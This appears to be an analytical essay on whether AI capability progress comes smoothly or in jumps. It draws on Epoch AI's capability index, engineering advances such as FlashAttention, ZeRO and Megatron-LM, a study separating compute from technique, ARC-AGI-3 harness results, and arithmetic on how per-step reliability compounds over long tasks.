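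An older table from Epoch AI goes back to December 2021 and contains two larger steps, 8.7 points for GPT-3.5 and 7.2 for GPT-4. GPT-4 came a year after GPT-3.5, so its step roughly fits a trend of 8 points a year. GPT-3.5 was ahead of the trend, but its score is very uncertain, with a range of 104 to 122. Epoch AI advises caution with all scores from before 2023.

The change of slope mattered more than either jump. A forecaster who started from the record score in February 2024 and added 8 points a year would have predicted about 145 by June 2026. The actual score was almost 18 points higher, or more than two extra years of progress at that rate. The forecaster would have correctly expected no large discontinuity but badly underestimated how capable the models would be.

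Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. Growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, also sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Epoch AI separately compared several possible curves and found that two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best predictions on three of four metrics. The line for reasoning models starts with a one-off jump and then rises two to three times as fast as the other line.

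In older technologies, progress often sped up after a jump. AI Impacts found a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of its 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the highest known temperature of superconduction was rising by 0.41 degrees a year before the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 set its record, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress after it rather than a return to the old pace.

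### Why a composite index looks smooth

The index would look fairly smooth even if individual abilities improved in jumps, because each model has a single capability score that has to fit its results on many benchmarks. If a new method greatly improves a model's mathematics but not its other abilities, the score rises less than the mathematics results alone would suggest, since it also has to fit the other results.

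A benchmark also measures progress only within a limited range of model capability. In the formula above, a model with capability far below the benchmark's difficulty scores near zero and one far above it scores near 100 percent, so in both cases further gains in capability barely change the score. The index can keep rising because harder benchmarks still measure gains after easier ones reach their ceiling. A single benchmark may go from its floor to its ceiling during a small part of that rise.

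According to QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was about 5 percent when the problems came out in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, corrected many faulty problems in between and reduced the set from 50 to 43. But the increase is far too large for these changes to explain most of it.

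Steady growth in ability could have produced this rise. Under the index's formula, a model whose capability grew at a constant rate from the first score to the last would pass 50 percent after about six months. It would go from 20 to 80 percent in slightly less than six months. For most of the other eight months, its score would be near the bottom or top of the scale. These figures are calculated, not taken from actual monthly scores. A sudden rise on one test therefore isn't good evidence of a jump in underlying ability. Similarly, a particular ability could jump even while a composite score changes smoothly.

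Frequent releases also make the index smoother. GPT-4 held the record for about a year, but The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive* reports that the typical record since then has lasted about seven weeks. If companies had released models half as often, the same progress would have come in steps about twice as large. The record also belongs to whichever company is ahead, so a slow year at one developer doesn't show up in the record as long as another does well.

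The smallest steps are close to the noise in the scores. Epoch AI refits the index whenever new results arrive, so a model's score can change without new tests of that model. GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, 153.3 and 153.8 in three versions of the table, a spread almost as large as the average step between records. The steps to o1-mini and o1 are large enough to remain after such revisions. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which would make the scores overstate the models' general ability. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report on moving the index to a new statistical model with better estimates of uncertainty, so the exact scores may change again.

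### Utilisation as clusters grew

None of this shows that accumulated engineering improvements caused the smooth trend. One way to look for their effect is to see how efficiently developers have used their chips over time. In a comment on Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a reader listed the utilisation of several well-documented training runs:

| Run | Year | Chips | Utilisation |
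|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | one V100 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | about 6,000 TPU v4 | 46% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | about 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | about 16,000 H100 | 38–43% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | about 32,000 H100 | 39% |

The reader said that an AI model wrote most of the comment, with many corrections by hand, so the numbers may be unreliable. The runs also used different chips, and the figure for Llama 4 is relative to the chip's peak speed for 16-bit numbers. If the run used a shorter format with a higher peak, its real utilisation was lower. Companies may also be more willing to publish results from successful runs. Still, the highest value is less than twice the lowest, and there is no clear upward trend.

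Byrnes expects this. He argues that limits on utilisation and number formats cap systems improvements, so they can't keep multiplying efficiency by ten every two years. The work still never ends, he argues, because every increase in the speed or number of chips creates new bottlenecks. Faster chips spend more time waiting for data, and larger clusters spend more time communicating. He compares engineers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

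He also gives a rough breakdown of the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2: 8x from better data, 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms and 2.5x from systems improvements. On a log scale, systems improvements account for about 14 percent of the total. He presents this as a plausibility check, and other combinations would fit equally well.

The 100 percent ceiling also limits how large a jump in progress better utilisation could cause. Going from 40 to 100 percent would be worth about eight months of progress at Amodei's rate of 4x a year. The limit doesn't apply to enabling improvements, since utilisation measures only how efficiently the chips perform a run that already works.

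### Byrnes's charge of double-counting

Byrnes uses the ceiling to question Amodei's estimate that efficiency improves by about 4x a year. Over seven years, that rate would give a gain of about 16,000x. Byrnes allows for slower progress at the start and takes Amodei to mean at least 3,000x. He can't see where so large a gain would come from, since he estimates a far smaller one from better learning algorithms. He doubts that techniques for handling long texts could account for the rest, and suspects that Amodei counts some systems improvements that belong to the growth in compute.

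One of his examples is a company that trains at 60 percent utilisation. It buys more chips, and utilisation falls to 40 percent because the chips spend longer communicating. Its engineers then write better code and bring utilisation back to 60 percent. Amodei might count this as a 1.5x gain from better algorithms. But anyone measuring the company's compute would see more chips at the same utilisation as before, so their figure for compute growth would already include the 1.5x, and multiplying the two figures would count the same gain twice.

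In his other example, a company buys chips that can work with shorter numbers, and its engineers adapt the training code so that using shorter numbers barely reduces the model's performance. The cost falls by a factor of 1.3. An outsider would attribute this saving to the new chips, because their peak speed per dollar is higher, while the company might attribute it to its engineers.

Whether Amodei makes this mistake depends on what his figure includes. In the passage Byrnes quotes, Amodei says that new generations of hardware have the same effect as better algorithms, and that the older estimate of 1.68x a year left out efficiency and hardware. If his 4x includes both, a forecaster can multiply it by the growth in spending, but multiplying it by the growth in FLOP would count the hardware twice. One reader pointed out that Amodei was estimating the current rate, not an average over seven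 years. Byrnes replied that he would be surprised if progress were much faster now than in 2020, when there were more easy gains to find. He also acknowledged that he had no experience training language models and that Amodei knew far more about it.

Even if Byrnes is right about the accounting, systems improvements may still be essential to the trend. A cluster's useful output is

$$\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak speed of each chip} \times \text{utilisation}$$

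Suppose a developer's cluster becomes four times larger every year, and each expansion would cut utilisation by a third, as in Byrnes's first example. If engineers restore utilisation each time, useful compute grows by 4x a year. If they don't, it grows by about 2.7x. After five years without these fixes, utilisation would have fallen from 60 to 8 percent, and useful compute would have grown by a factor of 135 instead of 1,024. With the fixes, measured utilisation is still 60 percent, so engineering appears to have contributed nothing, even though growth on a log scale would have been 29 percent lower without it. The loss might be even greater in practice, because few companies would keep buying chips if 92 percent of their capacity sat idle.

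Keeping utilisation constant as scale grows is therefore part of what keeps compute growing smoothly. Byrnes himself says that a flat figure can hide a lot of innovation. But it doesn't show how large each innovation was. Engineers might have kept pace through hundreds of small improvements or through a few large ones that arrived at the right time, and only the first would support premise 1.

### Compute and the "secret sauce"

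The most direct attempt to divide recent progress between compute and technique comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. If $y$ is a model's score after a correction for guessing, and $C$ is its training compute, their equation is

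$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta \log_{10} C + \text{period} + \text{company} + \text{model}$$

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which avoids the problem that scores flatten as they approach 100 percent. The period term captures techniques that spread to all developers. The company term, or "secret sauce", captures anything that lets one developer consistently get more from the same compute, including private datasets and better engineering. The model term captures whatever remains.

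Ten times more compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. To see what drove progress, the team compared the best model in the first period with the best in the last. They also compared the first model to reach a modest score of 15 percent with the smallest later one that could do so:

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best models: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Small models: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
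|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared technique | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company technique | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model-specific effects | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, extra compute accounts for more than the whole improvement. GPT-4.5 used an estimated 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and used it less efficiently by OpenAI's own standards. Small models, by contrast, have become more efficient. Minitron 4B matched Flan-UL2 with about a fiftieth of the compute, and shared techniques and company-specific ones contributed about equally to the reduction.

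Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th. Gains from technique were therefore uneven from model to model, while the best scores at the frontier mostly followed compute. This explanation for smooth progress differs from the averaging in premise 2.

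Shared technique may not have advanced smoothly either. It made training 7.5 times more efficient between the first and last of the study's three periods, or about 3.4x a year. But the regression estimate was already 7.8x by the middle period, so all of the gain came in the first half. With only three periods and wide margins of error, this unevenness could easily be noise. Estimates for major developers alone rose more evenly but were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

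The frontier result depends heavily on compute figures that companies don't publish. For the large closed models, Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and they put GPT-4.5 at about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. Epoch AI gives a speculative estimate of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released several months later. If GPT-4.5 used the same amount, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to about 2.2, and the puzzling negative effect for the model itself would shrink equally. Compute would still be the largest factor, as it was when they left out every model whose compute figure came from LifeArchitect.ai.

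A more serious limitation is that the main analysis leaves out reasoning models, because the team had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When the team added ten reasoning models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the biggest factor. The study therefore provides little evidence about the period since late 2024, when the Epoch index rose fastest.

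Its method also can't separate systems improvements from compute. The team calculated training compute from the number of parameters and tokens, so the equation has no separate term for better kernels, parallelism schemes and networks. If such work made a larger run affordable, the whole benefit counts as scaling.

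## Single engineering changes that removed a barrier

Some kernels and parallelism schemes let developers do training runs that had been impossible at any price. These enabling improvements are the strongest evidence against premises 1 and 2, because a single one can allow model sizes or text lengths that years of small efficiency gains had not made possible.

Memory limits show most clearly the difference between making a training run faster and making it possible. On a chip with 32 GB of memory, a run that needs 31 GB works, but one that needs 33 GB stops with an error. Doubling the speed of the code would not make the larger run fit, but cutting its memory use by 1 GB would.

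A multiplier can't express this kind of gain, because it compares the cost of the old method with the cost of the new one. Above the memory limit, the old method fails however much the developer spends, so there is no old cost to compare. Below the limit, the two costs may be nearly equal, so someone who tested the improvement only on small models would record a gain of a few percent, or even a loss.

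Many limits are less strict than this. A developer who runs out of GPU memory can keep some of the data in the computer's main memory and copy it across when needed. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) reports that this copying can take up to half of the training time. For a developer who can accept a run that takes twice as long, removing the limit speeds up training by about 2x, which is an ordinary gain.

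A defender of continuous progress can therefore argue that earlier work had already removed part of an apparent barrier, that people had another way to get the same result, or that their budgets limited them more than the barrier did. These arguments are much stronger in some cases than in others.

### How FlashAttention saves memory

Attention compares every token in a text with every other, which produces a table of scores. The table has about a million scores for a text of 1,024 tokens, 268 million for 16,384 tokens, and 4.3 billion for 65,536 tokens. At two bytes per score, the largest table takes 8.6 GB, and a Transformer computes many such tables in every layer. Standard code writes each table to the GPU's main memory, reads it back to turn the scores into weights, and then reads the weights back to calculate the result.

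*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) computes exactly the same result without storing the table. A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory beside its processors. On Nvidia's A100, the main memory holds 40 or 80 GB, while each of the 108 processors has only 192 KB of fast memory. The fast memory moves data about ten times as quickly.

FlashAttention works through the table of attention scores in small blocks, a technique called tiling. The kernel loads a few tokens into fast memory, computes their scores, adds their contribution to the result and discards the scores.

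The difficulty is that attention turns scores into weights with a function called softmax. The weight of token $i$ is

$$\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_i$ is its score. The sum in the denominator covers all the tokens, so it seems that the kernel must see every score before it can calculate any weight. A running softmax gets around this by keeping two numbers, the highest score so far, $m$, and a running total, $\ell$. When a new score $s$ arrives, the kernel updates them:

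$$m' = \max(m, s), \qquad \ell' = \ell\, e^{m-m'} + e^{s-m'}$$

Suppose the scores are 1, 3 and 2. After the first score, $m$ and $\ell$ are both 1. The second raises $m$ to 3, so the old total shrinks to 0.135 before the new score adds 1, which gives 1.135. The third adds 0.368, for a final total of 1.503, the same as calculating everything at once. The kernel rescales its partial result in the same way whenever $m$ changes. It subtracts the highest score because $e^s$ becomes too large for the chip's usual number formats once $s$ reaches about 89.

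Training uses the attention weights again to calculate the corrections to the parameters. Standard code keeps the whole table of weights until then. FlashAttention keeps only $m$ and $\ell$ for each token and recomputes each block when it needs it. This saves time because arithmetic on a GPU is fast compared with moving data. In a test on a medium-sized GPT-2, FlashAttention did 13 percent more arithmetic than standard attention but moved 4.4 GB of data instead of 40.3 GB, and finished in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

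With FlashAttention, the memory that attention needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than with the square of the length as in standard attention. Going from 1,024 tokens to 16,384 therefore multiplies the memory by 16 instead of 256.

### A 15 percent speed-up and a new ability

Using FlashAttention, Dao and colleagues trained BERT-large, a language model from 2018, to a fixed accuracy in 17.4 minutes. Nvidia's record-setting code had taken 20.0 minutes on the same number of chips, so FlashAttention made training about 15 percent faster. At Amodei's rate of 4x a year, a gain of that size represents about five weeks of progress. The texts were only 512 tokens long, so attention probably took a small share of the training time, which limited the overall gain from speeding it up (Amdahl's law). On texts of 1,024 tokens, GPT-2 trained about 1.7 times as fast with FlashAttention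 as with Nvidia's Megatron-LM software, and at least three times as fast as with Hugging Face's.

A Transformer with FlashAttention was the first to do better than guessing on Path-X, a test in which a model sees a black-and-white picture one pixel at a time and must decide whether a path connects two marked points. The picture is 128 pixels square, so the model has to process a sequence of 16,384 pixels. All earlier Transformers had either run out of memory or done no better than guessing, which gives 50 percent. The one with FlashAttention scored 61.4 percent.

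Path-256 uses larger pictures of 65,536 pixels. FlashAttention failed on it, but a variant that skips most blocks of the table scored 63.1 percent. Dao and colleagues knew of no earlier sequence model that had done better than chance on this test. They point out that the paths in Path-256 are shorter relative to the picture, which makes a high score easier than on Path-X.

One kernel gave a 15 percent speed-up on one task and the first sign of any ability on another, Path-X. On a chip without enough memory, no number of 15 percent speed-ups would have produced the Path-X result, which is a problem for premise 2. There is also no sensible way to convert the result into years of progress, since Transformers had made no measurable progress on Path-X before.

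The gains were more gradual on tasks with practical uses. When Dao and colleagues lengthened the texts for a small GPT-2 from 1,024 tokens to 4,096, its perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, fell from 18.2 to 17.5. On hospital records, a model's score rose from 52.8 with 512 tokens to 57.1 with 16,384, after a dip at 1,024. On court cases, it rose from 72.2 with 512 tokens to 80.7 with 8,192, then fell slightly at 16,384. Long sequences help with these tasks but aren't essential, so removing the barrier looks like a modest improvement rather than the jump seen on a task that is impossible without them.

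The first version of FlashAttention removed a barrier, the quadratic memory requirement, and later versions mostly improved speed. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), *FlashAttention-2* divided the work better among the GPU's processors.

### Precursors and substitutes for FlashAttention

*Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory* (Rabe and Staats, 2021) showed how to compute exact attention without storing the full table about five months before FlashAttention. On Google's TPU chips, its method cut the extra memory for 16,384 tokens from 1 GB to 17 MB. Standard attention failed at 65,536 tokens on the same chip, while this method handled about a million. But it was no faster than standard attention, and at 16,384 tokens it was about 13 percent slower when running a model and 35 percent slower when calculating corrections.

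Removing the barrier therefore took two steps. Rabe and Staats eliminated the memory limit but made the computation somewhat slower, and Dao and colleagues then made the method fast on GPUs with FlashAttention. This supports the continuity reply, because readers of the first paper knew that much longer texts were possible before FlashAttention appeared.

*Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (2018) described the running softmax as a way to cut memory accesses, counting both reads and writes, from four to three per element. Over the next few years, many researchers designed approximate forms of attention, often because they believed that exact attention needed quadratic memory. Rabe and Staats then used the running softmax to make exact attention memory-efficient in fewer than 60 lines of code. They write that the trick seems to have been "simply overlooked by the community".

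This counts against Cotra's argument that large gains are rare in things many people are already trying to improve. Many people were trying to reduce attention's memory use, yet the main idea behind the solution was public for over three years before these researchers used it. The existence of a precursor doesn't show that the improvement had to arrive gradually, or that anyone could have predicted when it would.

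*Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021) introduced S4, which replaces attention with a calculation whose memory use grows in proportion to sequence length. S4 solved Path-X about six months before FlashAttention, and a later revision of the paper reports a score of 96.35 percent. FlashAttention's 61.4 percent was therefore a record only among Transformers.

But S4 had also gone from guessing to a good score on Path-X in one step. Counting all models together makes the jump larger and puts it six months earlier. A substitute makes progress smooth only if it was already improving gradually on the same task, and no model had been doing that on Path-X.

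A stronger objection is that memory wasn't the only obstacle. Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, got a Transformer to 84.7 percent on Path-X with a larger model and a better way of encoding positions. Training the model beforehand to fill in hidden pixels in the test's own pictures raised its score to 93.0 percent. For this task, each block of 4,096 pixels attended only to itself and its neighbours, which takes much less memory than full attention. Some earlier Transformers had saved memory in similar ways and still scored no better than guessing.

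The training recipe therefore mattered a lot, and Dao and colleagues had also helped their model by first training it on smaller images. On this reading, several changes each helped raise the Transformer's score on Path-X from 50 to 61 to 93 percent in about a year and a half. Path-256 still fits the idea of a barrier better, because Amos and colleagues found that it required too much computation for their Transformers.

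Other work on long texts came in smaller steps. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a 2019 method that made longer texts practical by reducing the memory that attention needs, but somewhat reduced quality. Two later methods recovered most of the lost quality while keeping the memory savings. Byrnes thinks such work is probably very important but can't say how important, as one would expect of gains that can't naturally be expressed as a multiplier.

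### ZeRO and the 120 GB model

Training takes far more memory than storing the finished model. With the Adam optimiser and the usual mix of number formats, each parameter needs 16 bytes: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its correction and 12 for the optimiser's own records. Those records consist of a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages of past corrections. A model with 7.5 billion parameters therefore needs

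$$7.5 \text{ billion} \times 16 \text{ bytes} = 120 \text{ GB}$$

The GPUs that Rajbhandari and colleagues used had 32 GB of memory each. Adding more GPUs doesn't help under ordinary data parallelism, because each one has to hold a full 120 GB copy.

ZeRO removes these duplicates by giving each chip responsibility for one part of the training state:

| What 64 chips divide among themselves | Memory per chip |
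|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 GB |
| The optimiser's records | 31.4 GB |
| The records and the corrections | 16.6 GB |
| The records, the corrections and the parameters | 1.9 GB |

The last way of dividing the training state splits up the parameters too, so no chip holds the whole model. When training reaches a layer, the chips that hold its parameters send them to the others, which use them and then discard them. This increases communication between the chips by 50%, while the first two ways add none.

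The figures in the table are calculated and leave out the memory that a run needs for intermediate results. With only the optimiser's records divided among 64 chips, the calculated maximum model size was 7.6 billion parameters, but in practice the maximum was 6.2 billion. Rajbhandari and colleagues also divided the corrections in their experiments but had not yet implemented dividing the parameters, so the improvement reached users in stages.

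Even so, ZeRO abruptly raised the size of the largest model that fitted with data parallelism alone, from 1.4 billion parameters to 13 billion. If chip memory doubles every three years, developers would have had to wait almost ten years to get the same increase from bigger chips. On that assumption, ZeRO came close to meeting AI Impacts' definition of a discontinuity on this measure.

Almost nobody who wanted a large model had to wait for ZeRO, though, because they could use model parallelism, which divides the model among chips. Google's T5 already had 11 billion parameters. ZeRO was much easier to use because researchers didn't have to rewrite their models, and that probably mattered a lot to small teams. At the frontier, model parallelism worked well enough that ZeRO produced a far smaller jump than it would have otherwise.

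### Megatron-LM and tensor parallelism

Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, showed how to split each layer of a Transformer across several GPUs with only a few changes to the code. One part of a layer multiplies its input $X$ by a matrix of parameters $A$, applies a simple function $f$ to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix $B$. Dividing $A$ by columns between two chips gives

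$$Y_1 = f(XA_1), \qquad Y_2 = f(XA_2)$$

Each chip can calculate its own part without data from the other, because $f$ works on one number at a time. Dividing $A$ by rows would work less well. The chips would have to add their results before applying $f$, since $f$ of a sum generally differs from the sum of the separate values of $f$.

The second matrix is divided by rows, so that each chip already has the numbers it needs:

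$$Z = Y_1B_1 + Y_2B_2$$

The chips communicate only to add these two products together. Attention is even easier to divide, because a Transformer runs several separate attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, and each chip can take some of them. A whole layer needs only two such additions in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

Shoeybi and colleagues trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 GPUs, using tensor parallelism to split each of 64 copies of the model across eight GPUs. Their comparison model, which fitted on a single GPU, had 1.2 billion parameters and ran at 30 percent utilisation. The larger run was 76 percent as efficient per GPU, so its utilisation was about 23 percent. Tensor parallelism made it possible to train a model about seven times larger, although it would count as a loss if measured by utilisation.

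Megatron-LM fits the argument for continuous progress well, because it was a simpler way to do something that others had shown to be possible. GPipe and Mesh-TensorFlow, both from 2018, could already split a model across chips, GPipe by layers and Mesh-TensorFlow within layers. But they required developers to rewrite their models and rely on special software.

Tensor parallelism was also limited by its need for very fast connections, which existed only between the 16 GPUs inside one server. Rajbhandari and colleagues tried it on a model with 40 billion parameters spread over two servers, and each chip ran at less than 5 percent of its peak. With ZeRO added, models of 8 to 100 billion parameters ran at about 30 percent. A developer could have trained the 40-billion-parameter model without ZeRO by paying for roughly seven times as much chip time. Such a large gain from one improvement counts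 against premise 1, though less than if the model had been impossible to train without ZeRO.

### The largest models from GPT-2 to GPT-3

If removing memory limits caused a jump, it should appear in the size of the largest published language models. Rajbhandari and colleagues give sizes for the first four models in this table, and OpenAI's GPT-3 followed with 175 billion parameters:

| Model | Published | Parameters | Increase over the previous record |
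|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | |
| Megatron-LM | September 2019 | 8.3 billion | 5.5x |
| T5 | October 2019 | 11 billion | 1.3x |
| Turing-NLG | February 2020 | 17 billion | 1.5x |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 10.3x |

The record parameter count for language models rose 117-fold in 15 months, mostly through two large jumps rather than many small gains. On a log scale, GPT-3 accounted for 49 percent of the increase and Megatron-LM for 36 percent.

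GPT-3 was nevertheless only roughly eight months ahead of the trend in model size. Models had grown 11-fold in the year before Turing-NLG, and at that rate the further 10-fold increase to GPT-3 would have taken about eleven and a half months. It took a little over three months. The estimate is weak because the trend is based on four models in one year, and the very rapid growth before GPT-3 makes its own step look smaller.

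Budgets explain the timing better than memory limits do. By May 2020, Rajbhandari and colleagues could run models with up to 170 billion parameters efficiently on 400 GPUs. The largest model anyone had trained to completion with their software was Turing-NLG, a tenth of that size. Memory had stopped being the main constraint before GPT-3 appeared, but someone still had to pay for the computation. A model with ten times the parameters needs about ten times as much computation per token, and larger models usually need more tokens too.

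Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that ZeRO could fit a model with a trillion parameters on 1,024 GPUs. Training it would take 140 days if it needed no more text than BERT-large, and probably more than a year in practice. They called this the "compute power gap" and focused on models of about 100 billion parameters.

The most successful form of the continuity reply is that removing a memory limit lets developers train a larger model, but they still have to pay for the extra compute, and spending usually rises more gradually than the limit does. This does not guarantee smooth progress, because a developer can spend ten times as much on its next model. GPT-3 suggests that a developer's willingness to spend more can produce as large a step as a change in engineering, especially when earlier engineering has made larger models feasible.

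The gains from larger models also varied between tests and from one increase in size to the next. Megatron-LM cut the best perplexity on one standard set of test text from 15.8 to 10.8, but it raised the best accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage only from 63.2 to 66.5 percent. Turing-NLG, with twice as many parameters as Megatron-LM, reduced the perplexity only to 10.2.

### Waiting time in reinforcement learning

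Reinforcement learning creates a different engineering problem, because the model must write its attempts at a task before the training program can use them to correct it. A synchronous system waits for the last attempt to finish before it starts any corrections. If attempts take five minutes on average but the slowest takes fifteen, chips that each write one attempt and then wait are busy for only a third of the time.

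An asynchronous system lets each chip start a new attempt as soon as it finishes the last one. In this example, it could write attempts up to three times as fast. But some attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model, which can make the corrections less useful.

A threefold gain from one change would be large by the standards of the NanoGPT speedrun, but asynchronous training can't save more time than the old method wasted. The old method would also have produced the same attempts eventually, so asynchronous training acts as a speed-up unless attempts take so long that waiting for them makes training impractical.

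### GPT-6 Astra and the ARC-AGI-3 harness

Changing how developers run a finished model can have a much larger effect. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. The score depends on how few actions the model needs compared with people. A program called a harness passes the game to the model and sends the model's moves back to the game.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 results with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves. When the record of a game grows too long, this harness uses compaction to replace older material with a shorter version.

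| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different levels of reasoning effort. At the same level, the second harness added between 36 and 80 points and always cost less. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the second was about 3.7 times faster and used half as many tokens. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the second harness than with maximum effort in the first.

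This improvement required no retraining. It also fits the idea of removing a barrier, because a model that loses its reasoning after every move has to work out the game again each time, however capable it is.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described how the same two features affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The original harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages when the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut its output by a factor of six.

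Readers of that post could have expected a large gain for Astra, though perhaps not one this large. Adding Sol's 25 points to Astra's 62.7 gives about 88 percent, but Astra scored 98.6 at maximum effort. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of games.

The best reply in defense of continuity is that users had never faced this barrier, because OpenAI already used both features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. The Standard harness held Astra back in the test, so switching to the other harness mostly revealed an ability the model already had in ordinary use, rather than suddenly expanding what people could do with it.

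That reply doesn't cover the difference between the two models. Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8, which news coverage widely compared, came from different harnesses, according to The Next Web. On the Standard harness, scores rose from 7.8 percent for Sol to 62.7 percent for Astra, which is still a very large gain for models released within a few months of each other. ARC Prize calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in frontier capabilities. As with FrontierMath, though, an abrupt rise on one benchmark doesn't settle whether the underlying change was sudden.

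The harness result shows a weakness in the reply about budgets. A developer who wants to use a new parallelism scheme for a larger model has to pay for a larger training run, but a better way for an existing model to keep track of its work can be applied at once. In this case the better method was also cheaper. If some future model faces a similar limit in ordinary use, and not just in a test, the cost of computing would not delay the gain from removing it.

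## Whether smooth efficiency gains produce smooth capabilities

Suppose there is no barrier of the kind FlashAttention removed, training gets steadily cheaper, developers spend the savings on larger runs, and the loss falls smoothly. A model can still go from almost never succeeding at a particular job to succeeding most of the time in a short period. Such a jump would be an exception to Premise 3, the claim that capability rises smoothly when the loss falls smoothly.

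### A task with fifty steps

If a single mistake ruins a 50-step task, a model that gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, completes the task with probability $p^{50}$.

| Reliability per step | Average number of correct steps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 49.95 | 95% |

Between the first row and the third, the number of correct steps rises by 10 percent, while completed tasks rise more than a hundredfold. Someone who tried the 90 percent model on 100 such tasks would probably see no successes and might conclude that it lacked the ability.

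The faster errors fall, the more sudden this looks. Going from 90 to 99 percent means making a tenth as many errors, or halving the error rate 3.3 times. That takes more than three years if the error rate halves every year, but 13 months if it halves every four months.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a 2025 paper on long tasks, turns the calculation around and asks how long a task a model can complete half the time. The answer is

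$$H = \frac{\log 0.5}{\log p}$$

which gives about 7 steps at 90 percent reliability, 14 at 95, 69 at 99 and 693 at 99.9. Progress that seems to be tailing off on a test of single steps is therefore compatible with exponential growth in the length of task a model can finish.

Both formulas assume that steps are independent and equally reliable, but a model that can correct itself breaks that assumption. Suppose the 90 percent model learns to recognise a failed step and retry it once, with the same chance of success. Its reliability per step rises to 99 percent, and it completes 61 percent of tasks instead of 0.5 percent. A single new skill caused this rise, with no gradual fall in errors beforehand.

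A threshold can therefore come from how a score is calculated, from a model learning a skill suddenly, or from an ability becoming far more useful once the model no longer needs help. Researchers have argued mostly about the first two.

### Thresholds in the score

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and lists dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters and about $2 \times 10^{22}$ training FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about $10^{22}$ FLOP did no better than guessing, while those trained with $3 \times 10^{23}$ to $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP did much better.

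Experts could misread a failure, too. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded with about eight times as much compute and no major change of architecture.

Wei and colleagues saw that scoring might explain some of their examples of sudden gains. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can hide many small improvements as they add up. On six of the tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because sudden gains also appeared on tasks where the model only had to choose between options.

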